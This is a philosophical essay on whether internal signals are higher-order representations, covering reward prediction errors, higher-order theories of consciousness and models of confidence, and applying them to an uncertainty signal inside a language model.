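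Suppose that M's consumer is a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer when M is high, and that training favored this mechanism because it kept the model from giving wrong answers. Obscure names and spread support help explain why training favored it only if we add that they make wrong answers likely, so both are like the black dot on the floor of the maze. On Shea's theory, then, M probably means "my answer will be wrong".

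Neander's theory gives a different result if the wiring is a fork. The mechanism that produces M is then sensitive to the name but not to the support, so M represents the obscurity of the name, whatever the consumer gains by using it. Philosophers have had the same disagreement about the kimu, imaginary creatures invented by Paul Pietroski. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red, so they climb a hill every morning and avoid the predators in the valley. Millikan accepts her theory's implication that their state means "fewer predators this way", while Neander's theory implies that it means "red". Pietroski thought "red" was the natural reading, since a kimu might never have seen a predator and would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

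Now suppose that M has a different consumer, one that recalls facts about the person a second time when M is high. This takes time, and we assume it helps only when the support is spread. The minor poet with the much-repeated biography needs no second attempt, because one year already has most of the support. The celebrity who lied about her age does need one, although her name is famous. If a hundred websites copied the same mistaken date, the answer will be wrong, but a second attempt will produce the same date. The consumer's success depends on the support in all three cases, so M is about the support. More generally, on the consumer-based account, a state is about an internal state when its consumer's success depends on that internal state.

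Pain and Mann apply this reasoning to predictive processing, the theory that higher levels of the brain predict activity at lower levels and receive an error signal in return. They do not consider the theory settled. If it is correct, the higher level uses the error signal to adjust its model, and its later predictions improve when the signal correctly indicates how far off the prediction was. The adjustment needed depends on the prediction as well as the sensory input, so the input alone cannot explain the improvement. Pain and Mann conclude that the error signal is a metarepresentation, extending Shea's argument about reward signals.

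An internal state can also affect later processing without anything representing it. Similarly, Shea holds that a pattern in the relations between places on a rat's mental map is explicitly represented only if some separate property of the rat's internal states correlates with the pattern and later computation relies on that correlation. By this standard, spread support could make a model's answers more variable even if no activation represented that the support was spread. M would represent the spread only if M were a separate state that later processing used because it correlated with the spread.

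### Carruthers and the mindreading consumer

A state with several consumers might have several contents. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers used this idea to explain why some perceptions are conscious and others are not. D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes, does no better than chance when asked the angle of a slot, yet she can post a letter through one almost normally. Some visual states evidently guide her hand without making her conscious of the slot's angle.

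In Carruthers's theory, conscious perceptual states are available to a mindreading faculty, a system that attributes mental states to oneself and others. Systems for planning action use a perception of red as information about the world, and the mindreading faculty can use it to form thoughts about the experience itself. If a state's content depends partly on which systems can use it, the perception represents both red and an experience of red. The states that guide D.F.'s hand lack this second content because the mindreading faculty cannot use them. The theory is called dispositional because the faculty must be able to form a thought about the perception but need not form one.

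The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives an independent example of consumers changing content. Some blind people have used a device that turns video into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they feel only a tickling, but after controlling the camera themselves for a while, they perceive objects moving in space. This supports the claim that content depends on use. It does not show that availability is enough, because the signals presumably reached the systems that plan action from the start but gained spatial content only after those systems learned to use them.

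Availability is not enough for higher-order content, because too many activations would qualify. A mechanic can use the reading on a gas gauge to check whether the gauge works, but the reading is still about the fuel. If availability were enough, any activation that a language model could use to produce the words "I'm not sure" might count as representing the model's uncertainty, even if the activation had only ever responded to rare names.

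Alex Byrne raised the related objection that a second mindreading system might monitor the states that guide movement and give them higher-order content, even though the person could not report those states. Carruthers replies that this is extremely unlikely, because higher-order thought "doesn't come cheap" and seems to have evolved only once, among the great apes and their human relatives. He may be right that mindreading is rare, but he does not address how easily a state gains higher-order content once there is a mindreading system that could use it.

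Millikan's teleosemantic theory sets a higher standard for content, because the state's consumer must have succeeded in the past by using the state's correspondence to that content. Carruthers was willing to rely on either teleosemantics or theories that base content on the inferences a system is prepared to draw. The problem that content is too easy to acquire applies mainly to the inference-based theories.

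The theory also fits M poorly because it does not allow the higher-order content to be wrong. Whatever the perception represents in the world, it also represents an experience of that thing. Carruthers considers this an advantage over theories that posit a separate inner sense, which could malfunction and make an experience of red seem like an experience of orange. But if M is about the support, it should be possible for M to be high when the support is peaked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories of consciousness because he no longer thinks they are needed to distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. This does not refute the idea that consumers help to determine content.

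### Success, failure and detecting one's own errors

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, an essay on Shea's book of the same name, Rupert (2021) disputes the central role Shea gives to success. He argues that cognitive scientists try to explain departures from a null hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that what people read has no connection with what they later write. For example, after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people asked to name furniture are more likely to write "lamp". The explanation may involve representations, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Rupert also doubts that the brain computes functions tidy enough to fix content, because its networks interfere with one another and often combine on the fly. He suggests treating facts about a state's history as statistical variables and measuring how much of the variation in behavior each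 accounts for.

Shea replies that a theory of content doesn't have to explain every behavior cognitive scientists study. It should start from cases where correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, as when delusions disrupt someone's life. Success here need not be good, since a murderer can succeed too. Shea adds that statistical dependence matters throughout science, so it doesn't show what is distinctive about representation.

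Shea's approach is more useful for the uncertainty signal. Rupert's method might show how much M's past associations with obscure names and with spread support each contribute to a model's refusals, but, like Skyrms's list, it would not determine when M is mistaken. Rupert's point about untidy functions is harder to answer. If some consumers use M to decline questions and others use it to repeat recall, no single condition may explain its success.

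Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also links content to error, but through a system's ability to detect its own mistakes. He thinks theories like Dretske's face a dilemma. Few states would correlate perfectly with what they represent, because learners make mistakes throughout learning. But if a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's history may not determine whether its state represents houseflies, prey or small, dark specks.

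On Buckner's theory, a state represents whatever error-correcting learning would make it indicate better, if learning changed it at all. For example, an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking. When it hears none, it may learn to give quacking more weight in recognizing ducks. If such corrections tend to make its duck state a better indicator of ducks, the state is already about ducks, even though decoys still trigger it. The theory isn't circular, because the animal detects its mistake by comparing what it expected to see and hear with what it does, without already knowing whether a duck is there. Buckner excludes learning from an outside teacher's corrections, since the teacher would then supply the content that the theory is supposed to explain.

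An animal that can detect errors in its duck state still has a state about ducks, so error detection does not make a state higher-order. M's content would depend on how the system corrects it. If the system checked M against whether its answers were wrong, learning would tend to make M a better indicator of wrong answers. If it checked M against whether repeated attempts at recall agreed, M would become a better indicator of spread support. If it checked M only against other signs that a name was rare, M would be about the name.

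## Reward prediction errors as a test case

An animal that learns from rewards needs an estimate of the reward each action usually brings. It should raise the estimate when an action brings more than expected and lower it when the action brings less. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain respond to this difference between actual and expected reward, and neuroscientists call their response a reward prediction error. Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that even this simple learning signal is about another representation. This signal is easier to analyze than the uncertainty signal M because a short, well-supported formula describes how the brain computes and uses it.

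### The learning rule

For each action, the system stores a value V, its estimate of the reward that the action brings on average. A decision procedure chooses actions in proportion to their stored values. When the chosen action brings a reward r, the system computes an error δ and revises the stored value:

δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the system corrects at once. Suppose that the stored value is 4, the true average is 6, the reward this time is also 6 and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 2, and the stored value moves to 5. If the action keeps bringing 6, the next errors are 1 and 0.5, and the stored value moves to 5.5 and then 5.75. In general, if V₀ is the initial stored value and every reward equals μ, the stored value after n rewards is

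Vₙ = μ + (1 − α)ⁿ(V₀ − μ),

so the gap shrinks by the same proportion each time.

These corrections improve the animal's choices. If the only other action brings 5 on average and has a stored value of 5, the animal at first chooses the better action 4/9 of the time (about 44%). It chooses the better action half the time after one correction, and about 55% of the time once that action's stored value reaches 6.

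### What the dopamine neurons do

The rule came from computer science, and Wolfram Schultz and colleagues later found that dopamine neurons behave much as it predicts. A blog post about Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) describes their recordings from monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a cue, such as a sound or a flash. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When juice followed the cue, they fired in a burst at the cue but did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, they fired at the cue, then dropped below their normal rate when the juice was due. If the neurons simply registered reward, they would have fired in a burst at the expected juice too.

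The burst at the cue requires a slightly fuller rule, which counts changes in expected future reward as well as reward itself. Leaving out the usual discount for delay, it is

δ = r + V_after − V_before.

Let the juice be worth 1. An unannounced cue brings no juice but raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 cancels the fall in expectation from 1 to 0, so the error is 0. If the juice never comes, the expectation still falls to 0 but there is no reward to cancel the fall, so the error is −1.

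These recordings alone don't establish what the signal is about. The experimenters changed the monkeys' expectations by changing the cue, so the neurons might have responded to the combination of juice and a missing cue, without using any stored expectation. The input would then affect the expectation and the dopamine neurons separately. Shea's argument therefore depends on the learning rule and on what the brain uses the error for.

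### Shea's argument

Shea's test for metarepresentation is fairly strict, because it requires representing the content of another representation. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag. The remark that the price is lower than last week is a metarepresentation because it describes what the tag represents, while the remark that a dot-matrix printer made the tag describes only the tag itself.

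1. A signal is a metarepresentation if the condition for its being correct, or for the system's complying with it, concerns the content of another representation.
2. The stored value V represents the average reward for an action. That is a fact about the world, so V is first-order.
3. The consumer of δ is the mechanism that revises V, and it changes V in proportion to δ.
4. These revisions make V more accurate over time because δ normally matches the difference between the reward that V represents and the reward received.
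5. That difference is therefore the content of δ.
6. Since it concerns the content of V, δ is a metarepresentation.

According to Shea, the signal has two kinds of content at once. Its indicative content, which concerns what is the case, is that the stored value differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative content, which concerns what to do, is to revise the stored value up or down in proportion to that difference. In the example above, the indicative content is "the value stored for this action is 2 below the reward just received", and the imperative content is "raise it proportionately".

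The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and Pain and Mann state the same step explicitly when they extend the argument. We can test the premise by changing only the signal the revising mechanism receives. In the table, the stored value is again 4, the learning rate is 0.5, and the action brings 6 every time, including the time before.

| Signal given to the revising mechanism | Its value | Stored value after one revision | If this continues |
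|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus stored value | 2 | 5 | Approaches 6 |
| Reward minus true average | 0 | 4 | Stays at 4 |
| Reward minus previous reward | 0 | 4 | Stays at 4 |
| Reward alone | 6 | 7 | Grows without limit |

A signal that compared the reward with its true average would be accurate, but it would not correct the stored value. Varying the rewards would not help, because their differences from the average would themselves average to zero in the long run, and the stored value would wander without tending toward 6. Now suppose that the stored value is 8 and nothing in the world has changed. The useful signal is −2, which lowers the stored value to 7. The same reward now calls for a correction in the opposite direction, so an explanation of why the corrections succeed has to mention the stored value as well as the reward.

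It is less clear what the signal compares the stored value with. Suppose the action brings only 2 this time, although its average is still 6. The error is −2, and the stored value falls from 4 to 3, further from the truth. On Shea's reading the signal is correct, because the stored value was 2 above the current feedback. If the signal instead represented how far the stored value V is from the true average μ, it would be wrong. A consumer-based theory gives this alternative some support, since revisions help only when the stored value is wrong, and the error for a fixed V averages μ − V over many rewards. But both contents concern what V represents, so the signal is higher-order either way.

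### Could the signal be about rewards only?

Shea discusses deflationary readings, which explain an apparent metarepresentation as a state about the world, and considers the views of Carruthers and the philosopher Joëlle Proust on metacognitive feelings, such as feeling unsure. On the simplest deflationary reading, a reward prediction error represents "this reward is better than average". In a well-trained animal, the stored value is close to the true average, so the error correlates almost perfectly with how much better than average the reward is. The two quantities differ mainly while the animal is still learning, which is when the signal is useful.

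A better candidate is "this reward is better than this action has brought lately". With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value is half the previous reward, a quarter of the one before, an eighth of the one before that, and so on, plus a shrinking share of the initial value. After many rewards, the error is therefore almost exactly the latest reward minus a weighted average of earlier ones. Those rewards are events in the world, so this content would be first-order.

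The starting value counts against this reading. On the first trial the action has no record of past rewards, but the system may start with a guess of 4, and the error of 2 still improves it. The reading also fails if a stored value drifts. Suppose the action has always brought a reward of 6, but noise in the brain has lowered the stored value from 6 to 4. The latest reward is no better than earlier ones, so a signal about past rewards should be 0, which would leave the stored value wrong. The actual error is 2, which starts to correct it. Even when the stored value reflects past rewards perfectly, those rewards, like the black dot on the floor of Shea's maze, help to explain why a correction works only because they produced that value.

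One could also accept that the signal concerns the stored value but deny that it concerns the value's content. Perhaps the signal means only "strengthen this synapse", which, like the remark about the printer, would not be a metarepresentation by Shea's test. But a second animal might store high values as weak synapses, and it would have to weaken a synapse to make the same correction. Both corrections bring the represented reward closer to the received reward. This shared effect is a good reason to describe the signal in terms of content, though perhaps not a conclusive one. Within a single species, selection for the right change in content is also selection for the right change in synapses, much as selection for catching flies was also selection for responding to their images on the retina.

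### Evaluation instead of representation

Figdor agrees that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations. Figdor considers them evaluations of the system's states and actions relative to what the system expects. Figdor also uses prediction errors to answer Godfrey-Smith's objection that receivers don't need information about how far probabilities have moved. A receiver that already has a prediction needs information only about what the prediction got wrong, and a sender can save energy by leaving out the rest.

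Figdor gives three reasons for separating evaluations from representations. First, a belief is supposed to match the world, though it sometimes fails to, whereas an error signal is supposed to encode a failure to match. Saying that the signal represents this failure would require treating discrepancies as a new kind of object, which Figdor considers too large a commitment. Second, the signal only has to move the system toward better predictions, and even a false theory can predict well. Third, Figdor appeals to Dretske's xerox principle. If errors were representations, their content should pass along the chain from the senses to the system's model of the world, so part of the model's content should match the content of the errors it receives. This would make it harder to distinguish the model from the signal that corrects it.

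None of these reasons seems decisive. A carpenter can represent a plank as two centimeters too long without believing in any objects besides the plank and the gap. Shea's imperative content already covers the nudging. Dretske's xerox principle concerns information, which he distinguished from content. A correction can also be useful without the receiver copying it. For example, a pupil who learns that an answer of 4 is too low by 2 should write 6, not "too low by 2".

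Figdor also calls an error signal a misevaluation if the difference it encodes is not the actual difference. The signal is pessimistic if it exaggerates the error and optimistic if it understates it, and either can make someone correct a reaching movement by the wrong amount. If the stored value is 4 and the reward is 6, the actual difference is 2, so a signal of 3 is pessimistic and a signal of 1 is optimistic. Figdor thinks error signals also differ from representations because misevaluations have a degree and a direction, while representations are usually just true or false. But a thermometer can also read two degrees too high, and few people would conclude that it doesn't represent the temperature.

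More importantly, the signal is wrong when the difference it encodes is not the actual difference, so it has a correctness condition, and that condition concerns what the stored value represents. Shea's first premise requires only this. Figdor may have good reasons to reserve the word "representation" for other states, but that hardly affects whether the signal is about something inside the system.

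### From stored values to predictions

The reward system stores a single number for each action. Predictive processing, if it describes the brain correctly, involves models of many causes in the world, so Pain and Mann have to adapt Shea's argument to it. They hold that the error is about the prediction a model sent, not the model itself. They describe predictive processing systems as "multi-tasking actor-critic systems". In the simpler actor-critic system, one part chooses actions and another learns their values. If the error is a metarepresentation when the system predicts only reward, they see no special reason to deny that it is one when the system predicts many other things.

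One of Pain and Mann's examples fits this conclusion poorly. Someone wakes at night, sees a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Pain and Mann assign the first-order content "there is a sinister figure" to both the early predictions and the early errors. Their general argument suggests a different content for the errors. The sight of the clothes requires a large revision if the brain predicted a figure and little or none if it predicted clothes, so a useful error signal must depend on what the brain predicted.

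Pain and Mann also consider the objection that their account is circular. An error, as a metarepresentation, needs a first-order representation to be about, but that representation seems to depend on errors to stay accurate. They reply that how a representation gets its content is separate from how it stays accurate. In their account, a model gets its content from its structural resemblance to the world. For example, the probabilities linking the parts of a rat's model resemble the causal links between a lever, food and what the rat senses. The brain might start with a rough resemblance that evolution built in, then use errors to improve it.

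The distinction seems right, but a stored value of 4 can't get its content from resemblance, because a single number has no internal structure. Its content can come instead from how the decision procedure uses it. That procedure chooses well when the stored values match average rewards, so the values represent average rewards. The account isn't circular, because the error gets its content from a different mechanism, the one that revises the values.

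### Thermostats and other feedback devices

If Shea's argument works for dopamine, it may also work for much simpler systems. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 computes a difference of 3 and turns on the heating. If the setting represents the temperature the room should have, then whether the difference is correct depends on what the setting represents, so by premise 1 the difference is a metarepresentation. The counterfactual test gives the same result. With the room still at 17, the heating should come on if the setting is 20 and stay off if it is 15, so the useful signal depends on the setting as well as the room.

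Pain and Mann count explicit design among the processes that can give a device a function, so they cannot deny that a thermostat's setting has content of its own on the grounds that its function comes from a designer. One could instead require that the signal's consumer have the job of correcting the representation. This would exclude the thermostat, because the heater changes the room and leaves the setting alone, but it would still include the reward error. The requirement is too strict for our purposes, however. If M makes a model decline to answer when the support is spread, the consumer acts on a fact about the support without correcting it, so the requirement would rule out a higher-order content for M whatever else was true of it.

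It seems better to accept that some very simple devices have metarepresentations. A navigation program that predicts a ship's position, compares the prediction with a satellite reading and corrects its estimate satisfies Shea's premises about as well as the dopamine system does. This is less strange than it sounds, because metarepresentation in Shea's sense requires no concepts, and Shea notes that reward prediction errors may occur even in insects. A feedback device like a cistern would not qualify, because the rising water lifts a float until it closes a valve, and no separate state represents the intended level. Since such simple devices can have metarepresentations, finding one in a language model would be weak evidence that the model can think about its own mind.

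M also differs from the reward error δ in that it cannot get a higher-order content from a comparison with feedback. At the end of a question, the model has no feedback to compare with its support for the candidate answers. (Gradient descent compares outputs with targets during training, but it computes that error outside the forward pass that produces M.) The test that favored the stored value still applies to M, though. We can hold the question fixed, vary the support, and ask whether M's consumer would then need a different signal to do its job.

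## What a mistaken higher-order representation would look like

If M is about the model's support for candidate answers, it can be wrong about that support even when the model has represented the question correctly. People seem to make errors of this kind. Someone may correctly remember that a shop closes at six and yet feel that she is only guessing, which is a mistake about her own memory. She may also be wrong about the shop but right about her memory, if she vividly remembers the wrong closing time and feels that the memory is vivid.

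This suggests that we can test what M is about by looking for questions on which it would be correct if it were about the name but mistaken if it were about the support, or vice versa.

### The four cells

The table sorts birth-year questions by whether the name is obscure or common and whether the support is spread or peaked. It shows whether a high M is mistaken under each candidate content. A low M is correct wherever a high M is mistaken.

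| Cell | Example | "The name is obscure" | "The question is hard" | "My support is spread" | "My answer will be wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, spread | A person the model knows nothing about | Correct | Usually correct | Correct | Usually correct |
| Obscure, peaked | The minor poet with the much-repeated biography | Correct | Usually correct | Mistaken | Usually mistaken |
| Common, spread | The celebrity who lied about her age | Mistaken | Depends on how many people know the true year | Correct | Depends on which year the model gives |
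| Common, peaked | A well-documented politician | Mistaken | Usually mistaken | Mistaken | Usually mistaken |

"The name is obscure" and "my support is spread" get the same verdict in the first and last rows, so a researcher can tell them apart only in the two mixed cells. The verdicts on the other two contents depend on more than the cell. Support can be peaked on a wrong answer, as with the date that a hundred websites copied, so separating "my support is spread" from "my answer will be wrong" also requires grading the answers.

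Mixed cells can be rare. In the earlier numerical example, 10% of all questions are like the one about the poet and 5% are like the one about the celebrity. In the chain, M is right about the support on about 93% of all questions and about the name on about 80%. Both figures are fairly high, but in the mixed cells alone, M is right about the support 93% of the time and about the name only 7%.

Singh and colleagues ask for experiments like this, where first-order and second-order accounts make different predictions. Researchers can look for mixed cells among existing questions or create them by changing a model's activations.

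### What makes it a mistake

A high M for the minor poet is a false alarm or a correct detection, depending on what M is taken to represent. The activations are the same either way, so a researcher cannot call M mistaken without first assuming what it is about.

Choosing the content that makes M right most often would bring back the best-correlate rule and its problems. A smoke alarm in a small kitchen may go off for toast far more often than for fires, but it is still a fire alarm. The rule also treats a state's errors as evidence that the state is about something else. If SEEING-RED, from Sebastián and Artiga's example, is about RED, it is mistaken whenever it responds to a red thing that RED has missed. But if this happened often enough, the rule would imply that SEEING-RED had been about red things all along and that those responses were correct.

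We need a standard of error that doesn't depend on already knowing the content, and we can use the harm that a wrong signal does to its consumer. For the consumer that recalls the facts a second time when M is high, suppose a second attempt takes 1 unit of effort and brings a benefit of 5 units if the support is spread and none otherwise. Compared with a low M, a high M then produces a net loss of 1 unit for the poet and a net gain of 4 for the celebrity. A high M helps the consumer only if the support is spread, so the high M for the poet was a mistake.

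Suppose M instead had a consumer that copies a name letter by letter when M is high, because the model tends to misspell rare names. With the same benefit and penalty as before, a high M gains 4 units for the poet and loses 1 for the celebrity. M's response to the poet, previously a mistake, is now correct, even though M's causes are the same.

To judge whether M is mistaken, we have to compare the average results of a high and a low M in each cell, with the consumer working as it did when training favored it. A single case isn't enough, because the second attempt at the celebrity's birth year may settle on the wrong year even though M correctly indicated that the support was spread, and a mistaken signal can also help by luck. This standard assumes that the consumer has a function, but we can identify that function from the consumer's history without first deciding what M represents.

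### Thoughts about experiences that do not exist

Philosophers have argued about mistaken higher-order representations mostly in debates about consciousness. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. A driver absorbed in conversation must be seeing the road, or she would crash, but she may not be aware of seeing it. Rosenthal holds that she lacks the thought that she is seeing the road. This thought would be a separate state from the seeing, and it would have to seem to her to arise directly, so a patient's jealousy doesn't become conscious just because a psychiatrist persuades him that he is jealous. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself. It would be conscious only if the person had a further thought about it, so the theory avoids an endless series of thoughts.

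Because the thought and its target are separate, they can come apart. Weisberg and Rosenthal, in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2025), distinguish three cases in which someone thinks "I, myself, am seeing red":

- Accurate: she is seeing red.
- Inaccurate: she is in fact seeing green.
- Empty: she is in no visual state at all. Philosophers call this a targetless higher-order thought.

Alex Byrne in 1997 and Karen Neander in 1998 both used such cases to challenge the theory. In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown pose a dilemma about someone who has a visual representation of red but is aware of herself as seeing blue. If her experience is of red, the higher-order state seems irrelevant to what the experience is like, but if it is of blue, the first-order state seems irrelevant. Rosenthal accepts that her experience is of blue, and that it would be the same if the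 first-order state were missing.

Ned Block argued in *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011) that the empty case makes the theory contradict itself.

1. Having a suitable higher-order thought is enough for being in a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious only if the person has a suitable higher-order thought about it.
3. Someone has the thought that she is seeing red but is in no visual state. By premise 1, she is in a conscious state.
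4. The conscious state is not her seeing red, because no such state exists.
5. It is not the thought either. She has no further thought about that thought, so premise 2 rules it out.
6. She is therefore in no conscious state, which contradicts step 3.

Block argues against what he calls the ambitious version of the theory. According to *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about his paper, a modest version is meant to explain only what it is for a person to be aware of a mental state, and leaves open whether a sensation can feel like something without that awareness. The ambitious version is meant to explain the feeling as well.

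### The replies

Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg reject step 4. On their view, a conscious state need not exist, because consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears. Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger, and a person can in the same sense be aware of seeing red although there is no state of seeing red. Weisberg (2011) accepts Block's charge that he abuses the notion of what an experience is like, but argues that the theory is incoherent only on Block's own version of that notion. Berger and Brown, in *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, similarly argue that several objections rest on the assumption that consciousness is a feature of mental states that actually exist.

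Richard Brown rejects premise 2 and step 5. He holds that the higher-order state is the one that feels like something, even though the person is unaware of being in it. This avoids positing conscious states that don't exist, but Weisberg and Rosenthal object that it implies there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Rocco Gennaro rejects premise 1. He holds that the theory was meant to explain how a first-order state becomes conscious, so without a first-order state there is nothing to explain.

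Block also doubts that a mere thought could matter to someone as pain does. Rosenthal's example of dental patients seems to answer this. Some patients report pain during drilling even though the relevant nerves are dead, and once the dentist explains this, they feel only the noise and vibration. Rosenthal thinks that fear and vibration led them to represent themselves as being in pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expecting pain may have caused an ordinary first-order pain, much as a placebo can relieve one, in which case the thought represented a pain the patients really had.

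Other proposed examples have a similar weakness. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in what they are looking at. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite evidence that the visual system can register the new feature while the person is still aware of seeing the old one. She may be wrong about her own visual state, but she may equally be wrong about the object, based on an outdated memory of it. Her awareness would be mistaken on either reading, just as a high M is mistaken on either reading when the name is common and the support is peaked. A case would be more informative if the object had not changed, but the visual system wrongly registered a change and the person reported seeing the old feature. She would then be right about the object and wrong about her visual state.

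Lau and Brown's example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, describe vivid hallucinations of faces and objects they know aren't real. If first-order visual representations depend on that area, these patients have visual experiences without such representations. But Lau and Brown acknowledge that none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, so other visual areas might have represented the faces. Lau and Brown also classify activity as first-order or higher-order partly by where in the brain it occurs, but location doesn't determine content. A state in the prefrontal cortex could represent a face rather than the seeing of a face.

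Rahnev and colleagues showed people striped patterns, with higher contrast at unattended places so that people could tell pattern from no pattern equally well everywhere. People still reported seeing a pattern more often at the unattended places, whether or not one was there. The proposed explanation is that attention makes the visual signal less variable, but people apply the same threshold to attended and unattended signals. Suppose a pattern raises the average signal from 0 to 1 at attended places, where the standard deviation is 1, and from 0 to 2 at unattended places, where the standard deviation is 2. The patterns are then equally easy to distinguish from noise. With a threshold of 1.5, people would report 31% of the attended patterns and 60% of the unattended ones, and their false alarm rate would be 7% at attended places and 23% at unattended ones.

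Lau and Brown argue that the brain has to represent how variable its own signals are to set this threshold, which would be a higher-order representation. If they are right, the threshold reflects a mistaken representation of the unattended signals. But the brain might also arrive at a threshold by trial and error, without representing the variability. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a rule that reports tampering whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold could be highly accurate without monitoring the activation as such.

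### Content without the state

Both sides in the debate over empty cases agree that the person thinks she is seeing red and that her thought is false, though they disagree about what her experience is like, or whether she has one. Her thought represents a visual state that doesn't exist, so its content can't depend on that state having caused it, whichever theory of consciousness is right.

The empty case, in which the represented state is missing, rules out any theory on which a particular higher-order state is about whichever internal state produced it. Dretske's notion of information can't provide the content either, because it leaves no room for error. A theory that bases content on history allows for the empty case. If past states of a given type helped their consumer because they corresponded to seeing red, a new state of that type has the same content even when the seeing is missing.

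A thought can also get its content from the concepts it combines, but M probably can't. Someone who can think about seeing and about red can think that she is seeing red, even if she never has. M is a position along a single direction and has no obvious parts to combine, so its content has to come from its history or use.

Most errors in M would be like Rosenthal's inaccurate case, because a model that has been asked a question usually has some support for candidate answers, whether spread or peaked. The closest thing to an empty case is ordinary text that contains no question, such as the news reports that activated Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" direction. If that direction represented "my support is spread", there might be no candidate answers for it to be about.

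Weisberg and Rosenthal note that the thought "I, myself, am seeing red" always refers to the person who has it. If she isn't seeing red, the thought ascribes to her a state that she isn't in, so it is false rather than entirely empty. We can treat M the same way. A high M would ascribe spread support to the model, and would be false if the model had no candidates. Likewise, a model's report of an injected concept when nobody has injected one would be a false claim about the model, provided that the report is about its internal states at all.

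Weisberg and Rosenthal also explain why errors about our own experience seem impossible. We can check sight against touch, but we are aware of our experiences only through higher-order states, so we have nothing to compare those states with. Researchers studying a network can check M because they can measure the support without relying on it.

### Views that leave no room for error

Self-representational theorists deny that the two states are separate. They hold that a conscious state represents itself as well as the world. Uriah Kriegel and Gennaro both hold that a conscious state has a first-order part and another part that represents the first, and Kriegel adds that there is no conscious state if either part is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that nothing seems to prevent the higher-order part from occurring alone. Refusing to call that part alone a conscious state would not change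 how things seem to the person.

A theory of this kind can rule out the empty case but still allow the inaccurate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Vincent Picciuto's objection that, on Kriegel's account, a first-order representation of green could still combine with the judgment "I am experiencing yellow". Picciuto proposes instead that the higher-order part quotes the first-order one, so its content would be like "experience: ___", with the perception itself filling the blank. A mismatch is then impossible, because the perception is part of the state that represents it.

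M could be wrong even if it quoted the support. Quotation would guarantee that M was about the right support, but M also represents that support as spread, and it might not be. If M quoted the support, it would also contain it, and so would differ according to which years the model favored. A signal that only measured the spread would be the same for a tie between 1950 and 1952 as for a tie between 1850 and 1852.

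On a stricter view, neither M nor the spread of the support could change without the other, so M could never be wrong about the support. M could still be a representation, since a paint sample card represents a shade by having it and can't be wrong about its own shade. Singh and colleagues treat the ability to separate an introspective mechanism from the first-order one as a testable sign of metarepresentation rather than part of its definition, because some theories don't require this separability.

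The stricter view changes what we can learn from the mixed cells. If M can misrepresent the support, a high M for the minor poet might be an error. On the stricter view, M is inseparable from the spread of the support, so a high M with peaked support is impossible, and one clear example would refute the view for that signal. The view also implies that nobody could raise M while holding the support fixed, because any intervention that raised M would also spread the support.

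## Confidence and evidence strength in the human brain

Neuroscientists have long tried to change how confident people are in a decision without changing the decision. Most of their experiments use simple perceptual choices. A person watches a cloud of dots, judges whether it is drifting left or right, and estimates how likely it is that she was correct. Her confidence might reflect the strength of the motion on the screen or how clearly her visual system settled on one direction. The two usually vary together, as obscure names and spread support do, so we can ask the same question about confidence as about M, with the sign reversed.

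### First-order and second-order models

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of confidence. The true direction of motion, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The brain receives evidence X_act, which equals d plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The person chooses "right" if X_act is above zero.

In the first-order model, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

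confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|/σ²)).

With σ = 1, evidence of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73, and evidence of 2 gives 0.98. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because evidence against the choice would have changed the choice.

The postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice, so X_conf = X_act + X_new. If X_act was 0.5 and X_new is −1, the person chose "right", but her total is now −0.5. Her confidence drops to 0.27, so she thinks she probably made an error.

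In the second-order model, X_conf is a separate noisy sample of the same motion, with a correlation of ρ with X_act. The system that computes confidence has X_conf and the person's action a, but not X_act. It calculates

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d),

and confidence is the result for the direction she chose. The last factor is the probability that she would have acted as she did if d were the true direction. To find it, the model averages over the values that X_act might have had. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging how well somebody else is doing.

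Suppose both samples have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 0.6 and the person has chosen "right". If X_conf is 0, it favors neither direction, but her confidence is still 0.69 because she usually chooses correctly, so her choice is evidence that the dots moved right. If X_conf is −1, her confidence is 0.34. When ρ is 1 and the two samples are equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one.

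| Prediction | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises with stimulus strength after correct choices and falls with it after errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can tell that they have just made an error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making a choice affects confidence in it | No | No | Yes |

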